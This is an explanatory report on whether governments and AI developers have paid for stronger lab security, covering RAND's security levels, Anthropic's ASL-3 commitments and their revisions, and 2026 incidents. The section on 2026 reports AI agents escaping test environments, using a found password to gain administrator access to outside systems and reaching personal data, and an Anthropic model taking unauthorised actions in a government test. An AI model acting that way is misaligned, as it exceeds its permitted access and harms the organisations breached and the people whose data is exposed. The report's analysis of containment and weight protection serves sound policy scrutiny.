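# Evidence on whether governments and AI developers have paid for stronger lab security

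## What lab security protects and what counts as paying for it

Lab security is the measures that keep outsiders, spies and disloyal staff from taking an AI company's trained models and the research knowledge behind them. It matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. China hawks argue for more of it because they want to keep American AI from the Chinese government. Safety advocates argue for it because they worry that a thief could misuse a stolen model or develop it further without safeguards. Both groups can call the matter urgent without giving anything up, but strong protection takes money and skilled staff and slows research. What companies and governments have given up for lab security is therefore better evidence of how much they value it than what they say about it.

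### Weights and algorithmic secrets

A trained AI model consists of its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, examines how to protect them, drawing on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It focuses on weights because they result from all the expensive parts of developing a model, namely computing power, training data and improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids those costs but still needs chips to run the model, and RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). He also needs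 the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights.

The value of stolen weights depends on who steals them. A rival state would gain time. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, a key adversary that stole weights could erase years of technological advantage. A criminal or terrorist group would get a capable model that nobody monitors. A developer can watch its customers for signs of misuse and close their accounts, but it can't do either to a thief running a copy on his own machines. The thief can also strip out the model's trained-in refusals. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls such safeguards "effectively meaningless" in models whose weights anyone can download, and the same reasoning applies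 to stolen weights.

Frontier weights run to terabytes, which makes them harder to steal because copying them takes time and leaves traces. A cap on how fast data can leave the system (an egress limit) slows copying further. Commercial use makes defense more difficult, because customers send queries over the internet at all hours and the developer can't keep the weights offline.

Algorithmic secrets are the techniques and design know-how that make one developer's models better than another's. They would help a rival train its own models rather than run a copy of someone else's. They are also much harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal one. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, so that fewer people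 know each secret and hardly anyone knows them all. They conclude that keeping secrets from the most capable states might require a developer to restrict remote work, travel and communication, which would seriously disrupt how AI researchers normally work.

People also use the word "theft" for distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. In a joint report published in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Distillation requires access to a model's answers but not its weights. RAND did list it among its 38 routes of attack, so not everyone separates it from stealing weights. But the defences differ. Guarding the weights does little to stop a customer from distilling a model by asking it a million questions. Blocking suspicious accounts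 can help with that, but it does nothing to stop an employee from taking a copy of the weights.

### Theft and containment

Containment is a separate problem from theft, though the news of 2026 made the two easy to confuse. It means keeping a developer's own AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) inside the computers they are allowed to use. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several more incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations, Google reported that Gemini had hacked three companies, and a Meta model hacked one. As far as the public accounts show, no outsider took a developer's weights in any of these incidents.

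Some measures serve both purposes. A network that lets little data out hinders both spies and straying agents, and an agent's copying of its own weights to an outside server would be both a theft and a containment failure. Many other measures serve only one purpose. Background checks on staff do nothing to hold an agent, and a better sandbox for hacking tests won't stop an engineer who has taken a bribe. Companies tend to announce all of these measures as "security", and much of the spending in 2026 came after containment failures, so a headline figure can overstate what anyone paid to prevent theft. Even a sincere and costly step can have mixed aims. When Anthropic put off a training run in November 2026, Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* gave the reasons as protecting the weights and improving the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches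 human values and intentions.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study defined five levels of protection for model weights, SL1 to SL5, according to the attacker each should stop. Companies and policymakers need a scale like this to compare one developer's security with another's.

| Level | Attacker | One typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Staff log in with multifactor authentication |
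| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stay on servers and never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave the weight store |
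| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights that aren't serving customers sit on a completely isolated network |

The levels are cumulative, and their demands rise steeply. A company gets most of SL1 by using modern platforms and standard products. SL2 is mainly industry best practice, applied without gaps. From SL3 on, the developer assumes that an attacker is already inside or knows a flaw nobody else has found, so it needs independent layers of defence, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND warned that SL4 requires far greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it, and judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Developers also had easier steps left to take. In the press release for the study, RAND (2024) named several priority measures, including cutting the number of people with access to weights and setting up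 programmes against insider threats. None was widely used, though RAND thought developers could manage all of them within a year.

The scale is less exact than the numbering suggests. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but increasingly disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about the output cap in the SL4 row, which some considered cheap and very effective and others considered useless and crippling. RAND offered its lists of measures as guidance, not as a compliance regime. If a developer reports that it has installed everything on the SL4 list, the public learns what it bought, but the report doesn't show that those measures would keep an intelligence agency out.

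### Known thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It also found that security varied across the industry and that closing the gaps would take substantial investment. RAND had earlier counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day was permanently leaked, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The two findings are consistent only if a leak by someone with a legitimate copy doesn't count as theft.

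On the public record, the finding of no confirmed theft from a frontier developer still appears to hold as of early December 2026. The closest counterexample is Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses and suffered two breaches in October 2026. For a limited set of accounts, the attackers reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", as Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators blamed the earlier breach on a financially motivated criminal group. Fireworks isn't a frontier developer, and nothing in either account suggests that a frontier model was taken. Attackers have also targeted the developers' partners. SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000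 model credit theft* (2026) describes a campaign in May against METR, which tests AI models, by intruders seeking access to frontier models. METR found no evidence that they had reached any non-public data.

Alper put the point a little more loosely in a Reuters story, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, writing that few cases of stolen weights are known. The Meta and Mistral leaks might be enough to make that statement true.

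None of this is strong evidence that the weights are safe. RAND noted that most intrusions by advanced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. We would expect a clean public record if the defences were working, but also if states hadn't seriously tried to steal the weights, or had stolen them without the public finding out.

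### Telling payment from talk

Revealed willingness to pay is how much an actor values something, judged by what it spends and gives up rather than by what it says. The most obvious evidence is money, set aside in a security budget or an act of Congress. Developers also give up staff time when engineers harden servers instead of building products. Research slows if only a few dozen people have direct access to the weights, because everyone else has to wait or work through a clumsier interface. A developer can also delay a training run until its defences are ready, or forgo revenue by refusing a customer who wants to run the model on his own premises, where the developer can't guard it.

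These costs don't convert neatly into one another, and companies rarely publish any of them. Four questions help to sort the claims:

1. Has the actor borne the cost, or only announced it?
2. Does the measure protect against theft, as opposed to containment failures, distillation or misuse by customers?
3. Does it go beyond ordinary commercial security? (SL2 is a rough floor here, since any careful technology company should want that much for its own sake.)
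4. Would it be costly to reverse?

Suppose a developer publishes a policy promising SL4 protection for its next model. The promise concerns theft and goes well beyond what ordinary commerce requires. But the company has not yet spent or given up anything to keep it, and unless a law or contract binds the company, it can back out by revising the policy and accepting some bad press. The pledge therefore shows very little willingness to pay, though outsiders can check in a year whether the company has followed through.

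Now suppose the company hires 60 security staff at $400,000 a year each, or $24 million a year. It bears this cost as soon as they start work. If 40 of them handle customer fraud, office computers and sandboxes for agents, only 20 guard the weights, at $8 million. A company that size might have employed 12 of those anyway to protect its trade secrets, which leaves eight extra people at $3.2 million. The company could also move those eight to other work next quarter. Depending on what counts as paying for security, it could accurately report $24 million or about an eighth of that.

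A delayed training run can be stronger evidence than either. Suppose the company announces that it will start its next run eight weeks late because it needs the time to protect the weights. At that point it has given up almost nothing, because it could change its mind the following week, but once the eight weeks have passed it can't get them back. How much of the delay counts depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the chips for the run were going to arrive five weeks late anyway, security accounts for three weeks at most. If safety tests would have filled those same three weeks, protecting the weights added no delay, however hard the engineers worked on it. If security did cause the three-week delay, and the model would have earned $100 million a week, the company put off up to $300 million of revenue, though it may recover some of that later. Even then, the delay doesn't commit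 the company to doing the same for future runs. A data centre built around hardware output limits would be a better sign of lasting commitment, because removing the limits would mean rebuilding it.

### Why low spending can mislead

Low visible spending doesn't prove that an actor cares little about security. Secrecy hides some of the spending. RAND accepted that developers hold security information they can't responsibly publish, and the joint report from the House committees has a classified annex, so governments may know and do more than their open documents show. An actor may also believe that the risk is low, perhaps because no confirmed theft has come to light. Even if that belief is mistaken, spending little is consistent with it. Some protection also can't yet be bought. When RAND wrote in 2024, confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted even while chips are using them,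 wasn't ready for production, and several of the SL5 measures still needed development. But an actor who badly wanted these protections could pay someone to develop them.

There is also a reason to expect companies to spend too little even when they see the risk clearly. Economists call it an externality: part of the harm from a theft falls on people other than the company that failed to prevent it. Suppose a security measure costs $200 million and cuts the chance of a theft from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion, the measure saves it $100 million on average, and a board that looks only at its own accounts will turn it down. If the same theft would do another $18 billion of damage to everyone else, through cyberattacks, say, or a lost national lead, then the measure saves $1 billion on average and is well worth buying. (All of these figures are invented.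 Nobody has good estimates of the real ones.)

RAND made a version of this argument without the arithmetic. It said that letting each company define its own security needs is reasonable while the company mainly risks its own money, but not once its security has broad consequences for society. The gap between the company's stake and the public's may be narrower than the example suggests, because a developer could lose its lead over competitors and its government contracts after a theft, and some executives surely care about harm to strangers. Still, if the public has more at stake than the shareholders do, a company will tend to spend too little on protection, and a government that believes its own warnings about stolen models has reason to pay for some of that protection or require it by law.

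## Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, 2023 to 2025

In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to commit itself in advance to security it might later be tempted to underspend on. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and promised stronger protection at each level. It also promised to pause training or hold back a release whenever its models needed stronger protections than it had in place. Anthropic would therefore lose time and sales if it was unprepared, which gave it a commercial reason to spend on security early. By the time it first activated the third level, ASL-3, on 22 May 2025, it had changed several of these terms.

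### The promise of 2023

ASL-2 covered the models of the time and required defences against opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic took a catastrophe to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to become relevant within a year or two and to take "substantial effort, investment, and planning to meet".

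Anthropic promised that non-state attackers, such as hacker groups, terrorists and industrial spies, would be unlikely to be able to steal the weights of an ASL-3 model, and that states couldn't steal them "without significant expense". The promise didn't cover about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state. Anthropic developed the detailed measures in consultation with RAND researchers before RAND published their study. It would store sensitive weights centrally, give staff access through managed interfaces instead of downloads, set decoys for intruders and maintain a team that attacked its own systems. It also promised to share training techniques only with staff who needed them, so the measures covered algorithmic secrets as well as weights.

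All of this had to be ready before Anthropic trained a model that required it. If it wasn't, Anthropic would stop training, and it committed to managing its finances so that it could afford to stop.

In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 2.0 and replaced the detailed ASL-3 measures with more general goals. Anthropic published the controls it was planning alongside the policy, but called the descriptions "non-binding". Two smaller revisions followed in March and May 2025. By the time Anthropic activated the standard, the main terms compared with the original ones as follows:

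| Subject | September 2023 | 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies | Unlikely to be able to steal the weights | Anthropic "highly protected" against them |
| States | Can't steal the weights without significant expense | In scope only if they use broad, untargeted methods |
| Anthropic's staff | Insider-threat programme with multi-party controls | In scope only if they have no access to systems that process weights |
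| Training techniques | Need-to-know access | Not mentioned in the security standard |
| Timing | Protection ready before training | Protection once Anthropic can't rule out the need, with interim measures allowed |
| Next level | ASL-4 capabilities and tests defined before training an ASL-3 model | Capability thresholds defined, safeguards left for later |

Anthropic retreated furthest on defending against states. Its earlier goal of making theft expensive for a state was already modest, and the 2025 standard doesn't cover a state that singles out Anthropic and uses new methods of attack or recruits one of its employees. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excludes such states on the grounds that an ASL-3 model shouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That may well be right about biological weapons, since a state that wants them can hire biologists. But it doesn't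 address the China hawks' worry that a rival state would use stolen weights to catch up in AI. According to TIME, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 it still judged itself vulnerable to nation-state-level attackers, and it aimed to have adequate defences against them by the time it needed ASL-4. Whatever Anthropic spent on ASL-3 is therefore weak evidence of what it would pay to keep its models from the Chinese government.

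### Why Anthropic activated the standard

The relevant threshold in May 2025 was CBRN-3 (CBRN is short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic would also have required ASL-3 security. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released earlier that year, fell well short of CBRN-3 but had improved on some related tests. Anthropic then decided to have the stronger protections ready for its next top model, whether or not that model needed them.

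That model was Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor on tests related to such weapons, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic also ran trials in which biosecurity experts graded how much the model helped novices plan a biological weapon. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that Opus 4 performed significantly better in these trials than Google search or earlier models.

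Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it hadn't concluded that it had, and it called the activation precautionary. But its own RSP required the activation, because Anthropic must treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it can show that the model is safely below it. Anthropic deserves credit for writing the rule that way and for starting work before the rule applied.

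Anthropic had a lot of money at stake. TIME put Claude's annualised revenue at over $2 billion, and under the policy Anthropic couldn't release a model at this level without the protections or an adequate substitute. "We really don't want to impact customers," Kaplan said while the company was finishing them. Anthropic's activation report mentions no paused training run or postponed launch, so stopping, the most expensive security measure the company had promised, seems to have cost it nothing in this case. The threat of a delay may have made Anthropic prepare in time, which was the policy's purpose.

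The activation covered two standards, and only the security standard concerns theft of the model's weights. The deployment standard deals with customers who try to get help with weapons, so the money Anthropic spent on meeting it did not protect the weights. Anthropic met this standard mainly with classifiers, additional AI models that scan questions and answers and block dangerous ones. It said these required moderate extra computing. It also offered rewards to people who found ways around the classifiers, and paid one researcher $25,000.

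### The main controls

For the security standard, Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls, of which it described four at some length.

The control aimed most directly at the weights is two-party authorisation. An employee who needs access has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A hacker who takes over one account can't reach the weights without also deceiving or compromising somebody else. Anthropic had discussed this control publicly in July 2023 and in 2025 described its use as "continued", so at least part of the cost came before Anthropic activated the standard.

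Software allowlisting blocks every program on staff computers that the company hasn't approved, whereas ordinary antivirus software blocks only what it recognises as harmful. This is less convenient for employees, who can't simply install a tool they need. Anthropic claimed only that allowlisting, together with its monitoring software, stops "less sophisticated malware".

Change management is meant to stop attackers from slipping malicious code into the company's systems. For the code repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure, Anthropic required extra reviews of some changes and a cryptographic signature on every change, and it made a named team responsible for the most sensitive parts. It used Claude to help with routine reviews and said the measures didn't significantly slow its engineers.

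The fourth control is an egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave the computing environment where the weights are stored. The minimum time a thief needs to copy the weights out is their size divided by that limit. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 10 megabytes a second (both numbers are hypothetical). Copying them would take at least 2.3 days. With a limit of 1 megabyte a second, it would take at least 23 days.

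A careful thief would need longer than the minimum, because using the whole allowance would be conspicuous. If he used only a tenth of the 10 megabytes, the copy would again take 23 days. He could shorten that by storing each of the model's numbers less precisely, which might halve the file but lose some quality, or by sending pieces through several exits at once if each had its own limit. A limit only delays the theft, so a 23-day copy would still succeed if nobody looked at unusual traffic for a month.

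A company has reason not to choose a very low limit, because it would block legitimate traffic. If customers receive a million answers an hour from the same environment, at 4 kilobytes each, they receive 4 gigabytes an hour, or about 1.1 megabytes a second. A limit of 1 megabyte a second would then block some paying customers even if nobody was stealing anything. A developer can separate customer traffic from everything else and inspect it differently, but that takes engineering work, and researchers who move large files every day will still notice the limit.

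Anthropic described its own limits as "preliminary". It expected the permitted rates to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very difficult to finish stealing the weights before someone noticed, which implies that they weren't low enough in May 2025. The work had already forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems, and Anthropic saw it as preparation for possibly keeping the weights on networks with no outside connection. Anthropic singled out this control, of the four, as unusual and experimental, and said that many of the others followed the practice of other security-conscious organisations.

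### How many people security took

In version 2.2 of the RSP, in force from 14 May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it expected the standard to require "roughly 5-10% of employees being dedicated to security and security-adjacent work". This often-cited estimate is not a fixed quota, and "security-adjacent" work could include jobs that have little to do with protecting model weights. The 2023 version had no such figure and mentioned only funding for "substantial capacity".

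In its activation report, Anthropic put the actual share at 5.2 per cent, just above the bottom of the range. A year earlier, shortly before the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, Anthropic had said that around 8 per cent of its employees worked on security-adjacent areas. It expected that share to grow, but the reported figure fell by about a third. Anthropic may have counted differently on the two occasions. Even if it didn't, the team may not have shrunk, because the company was growing quickly.

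Anthropic gave both percentages without head counts, so this example uses invented ones. If the company had 500 employees in 2024, 8 per cent would be 40 people. If it had 1,000 a year later, 5.2 per cent would be 52. The team would have grown by 12 people while the rest of the company grew by 488. If each team member cost $400,000 a year (also an invented figure), the 52 would cost about $21 million a year, or roughly 1 per cent of the revenue that TIME reported. Five per cent of 1,000 employees would be 50, so the company would have met its expectation with only two people to spare.

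Besides salaries, ASL-3 security took up staff time. Anthropic said in 2024 that the standard would change every aspect of its employees' daily work, and that its security team was spending a lot of time with researchers to keep them productive. A year later it reported that one set of controls hadn't slowed its engineers much. It didn't publish an estimate of the hours that staff lost to all the controls combined. Those hours might well be worth more than Anthropic spent on the security team, since more than nine in ten employees worked on something else.

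### The change of scope eight days before launch

The change that drew the most suspicion was to a footnote. Before 14 May 2025 the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly meaning employees whom a foreign government had recruited or coerced. The new footnote excluded all "sophisticated insiders", whether or not a state was behind them. Anthropic defined these insiders by access rather than skill, as anyone who has standing access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. It classed all other insiders as basic, and only they stayed in scope.

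Anthropic activated the standard eight days later. One critic, writing the day after the launch, objected that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the exclusion covered, and that it might be a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against organised criminals without being protected against insiders, since criminals commonly break in by taking over an employee's account. He suspected from the timing that Anthropic's defences had met the new requirement but not the old one, in which case the company might have been out of compliance until it changed the text. He allowed for innocent explanations, such as that Anthropic could have used temporary measures that were too expensive to keep.

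Anthropic called the change a "minor revision". By the critic's summary, Anthropic argued that the danger of amateurs making weapons with Claude didn't depend much on anyone stealing the model, and that the risks from a model able to replace an entry-level researcher didn't depend on theft either. The critic had some sympathy for the argument about weapons but not for the one about research, because a stolen model that could do a researcher's job would help a less careful rival speed up its own work. The critic also pointed out that ASL-3 security had to suffice until Anthropic's models reached the much higher ASL-4 thresholds.

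The suspicion remains unproven, but the policy created a strong incentive to do what the critic suspected. If Anthropic had missed the old bar, it would have needed interim measures offering the same level of assurance. If those had failed too, the RSP would have required it to delete the model's weights and not train a model of equal or greater ability until the security was in place. Changing a footnote took a proposal by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy), consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust and a vote of the board. When failing a standard has much worse consequences than revising it, a last-minute revision needs a better public explanation than "minor".

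The revision may have changed Anthropic's written commitments more than its defences. Two-party authorisation restricts the insiders whom the new footnote excludes, because an engineer with access to the weights can't use that access without a colleague's approval. So Anthropic was paying for some protection against these insiders while declining to promise that it would work. SL3, the nearest equivalent on RAND's scale, includes disgruntled employees among the attackers a developer should stop.

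### The promise to define ASL-4

In 2023 Anthropic had also promised not to train an ASL-3 model until it had defined ASL-4 and developed tests for early signs of it. The promise was meant to ensure that a developer approaching a dangerous level would already know what the next one required. On the day of the launch, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released an ASL-3 model without keeping this promise.

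An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 version had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but pointed out that the original promise had also covered detailed warning-sign tests. It also corrected its account of how openly Anthropic had made the change. The main page on the policy's history didn't flag the change, but a marked-up document linked from that page did.

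In the changelog for version 2.1, in March 2025, Anthropic had argued that defining tests for the next level in advance "would add unnecessary complexity" because dangerous capabilities don't arrive neatly grouped into levels. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This is a reasonable argument about testing, since a model could become very good at AI research while remaining mediocre at biology. Anthropic also did test Opus 4 against the higher thresholds before deciding that it didn't need ASL-4.

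For lab security, the missing ASL-4 safeguards matter more than the missing tests. By May 2025 Anthropic had said which capabilities would require ASL-4, and that ASL-4 security would protect weights against state-level attackers, but it hadn't specified the safeguards, which it planned to add in a future update. Its tentative 2023 sketch was more detailed. The goal was to make theft prohibitively costly for states, even with help from a significant number of employees and from the model itself. Anthropic thought this might require rooms built to the standards of the intelligence services, weights that stay encrypted while in use, and new security research, with "multiple years of advance planning". When it released Opus 4, Anthropic had no such list in a binding policy for outsiders to measure its progress against.

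### Cloud partners with access to the machines

The longest dispute began in November 2025, when Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude, as Amazon and Google already did. Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) argues that Anthropic was probably breaking its RSP, which promises protection against corporate espionage teams. Weights are no safer than the data centres holding them, and Claude's weights sit in many data centres belonging to these three companies, all of which also develop AI models. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's staff could physically access the machines, alter the access logs and copy the weights out of memory. Anthropic had published a paper on how to make this much harder, but most of the measures in it weren't standard practice in data centres.

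He didn't think it reckless. He considered the security commitments unrealistically ambitious and mainly wanted to know whether the policy meant anything. He also didn't expect a theft soon. He saw about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would judge an attempt worth the risk within a year.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions for the partners named, but that he couldn't discuss specific partners. This fits the activation report, in which Anthropic said that partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders and approval of access. Clinton then told Habryka by email that the May revision, which excluded sophisticated insiders,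 addressed the concern. The two replies are compatible if Anthropic requires partners to have the controls but doesn't promise that those controls would stop a partner's own leadership.

That reading depends on whether someone at Google can be an "insider" at Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, thought so and cited a US government definition of insider threats. He also doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners. Habryka had asked between 5 and 15 people, many with some background in security, and reported that nobody outside Anthropic understood "insider" as Karnofsky did. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's interpretation would count 2,000 to 3,000 people as sophisticated insiders, while readers of the policy would have expected 50 to 100.

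Karnofsky answered that he had in mind only people with authorised access to the weights, not everyone who could touch the machines. He didn't know why the policy had the broader wording and said he would push for a clearer version. His reading excludes far fewer people, which makes the standard harder for Anthropic to meet, because the company must then be highly protected against someone like a data-centre manager without authorised access. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic had that protection, though he said that the judgement wasn't his to make and that he didn't know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls.

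Habryka's reading of the text is the stronger one, since the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights" and a data-centre manager has such access in the ordinary sense. His case that the weights were actually exposed is plausible but indirect. Physical access is very hard to defend against, and RAND had judged in 2024 that the technology for keeping weights encrypted during use wasn't ready for production. But he was reasoning from what data centres generally do, without knowing what Anthropic had negotiated with these three companies. Anthropic could have settled the matter by moving the weights to its own buildings, but it didn't, and doing so would have meant giving up a large part of its computing power and a convenient way to reach customers.

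### Costs borne and costs avoided

Anthropic assigned people to ASL-3, changed how its staff worked and built controls before it was certain that it needed them. However, most of the identifiable spending went on ordinary good practice, and a company that had to reassure customers worth several billion dollars would have bought some of it anyway. Anthropic lists its certifications under commercial security standards as part of meeting ASL-3, but these are the sort that large customers ask for. Two-party access to weights and the egress limit are better evidence that Anthropic would make sacrifices specifically to protect against theft, because they slow down its own researchers and do little to win customers.

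Three of the changes to the policy clearly reduced what Anthropic might have had to buy. After it dropped its promises about states and insiders, it no longer had to make a targeted operation expensive for a state, or show that an engineer with access would fail to get the weights out. By leaving ASL-4 security undefined, it also avoided publishing a list of the expensive measures that would come next. The other changes didn't necessarily save money, since a company may drop a requirement because it is a bad one. Outsiders can't put a figure on the savings, and Anthropic may have spent some of the money on the same protections voluntarily.

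The commitment was also fairly easy to undo. Anthropic reserved the right to turn the measures off if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them. The RSP also let it lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold without comparable safeguards, provided that it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. TIME noted that no outside body could penalise Anthropic for breaking the policy, and in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite. The controls are probably more durable than the commitments, since a company is unlikely to remove a working approval system just because a document has changed.

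Much of the information needed to judge whether the standard worked isn't public. Anthropic hasn't said how many people count as sophisticated insiders, what rate its egress limits allow or what its partners agreed to. Its activation report lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the remaining tasks, but doesn't specify how many there were or whether any involved the weights. Outside auditors examined an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements, but Anthropic didn't publish their findings. Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a thief who knew the exact egress limit could copy the weights slowly enough to stay under it. The RSP provided for a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, not of whether its security would stop a thief.

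## Anthropic in 2026: reassigned engineers and a delayed training run

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. That promise had been the main reason to think that weak security would have consequences for the company. Nine months later, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next big training run, partly to protect the model weights. As far as the public record shows, no rule required the delay. It is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic was willing to give up than a compulsory pause would have been, but it doesn't commit the company to doing the same again.

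### The dropped promise

Jared Kaplan defended the change in an interview with TIME. Futurism quotes him as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Supporters of the rewrite also thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. Anthropic promised instead to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with more outside review. Inadequate security, which was supposed to halt a training run under the old policy, would now mostly lead to a report that embarrasses the company.

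Kaplan's argument works better for misuse than for theft. If Anthropic stops because it can't prevent customers from using a model for hacking, a less careful competitor may release a similar model, and the public would then gain little from Anthropic's restraint. But if Anthropic carries on with weights it can't protect, it may be training a model for whoever steals it, and a lead over China is worth much less if the Chinese government can copy the model. The argument still partly applies to theft if other American developers are just as exposed, because a thief can try to steal a new model from one of them instead.

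### Break-ins by Anthropic's own models

Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's interruptions over the summer had little to do with theft.

Anthropic described more failures of this sort in the S-1 it filed on 26 October, a prospectus that American companies must publish before selling shares to the public. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, four models escaped their testing environments into real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. An error during tests with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. An early version of one model kept working on an impossible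 task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system. It then obtained more credentials, changed settings and reached an individual's personal data. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models tried to evade human oversight or coordinate with each other.

The company suspended some of its cybersecurity tests and paused the riskier environments it used for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. This was a real sacrifice, but Anthropic made it for containment rather than protection against theft. The repairs may also help a little against theft, because a partner that mistakenly leaves a test system open to the internet makes it easier for human intruders to get in.

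An incident in April was closer to theft. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay on Anthropic's announcements, notes that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to release to the public, on the day the company announced it. The essay does not suggest that the group took the weights, but unauthorised use gives a criminal much of what he would want from a stolen copy until the developer notices and cuts him off.

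### Restricted clusters and 18,000 flaws

By autumn Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the whole industry to slow down. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons, neither of which concerns theft: AI was speeding up the development of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. He went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which combines proposals for legislation with steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily, several of which protect the weights.

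The most substantial measure is probably a set of highly restricted computing clusters, on which Anthropic trains and runs its most sensitive models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company designed them to make its weights and underlying technology harder to steal. As of November, the company also planned to move more of its research into similar environments to protect algorithmic secrets. That would probably hinder research more than securing the weights, because researchers depend on trying things quickly and discussing them freely.

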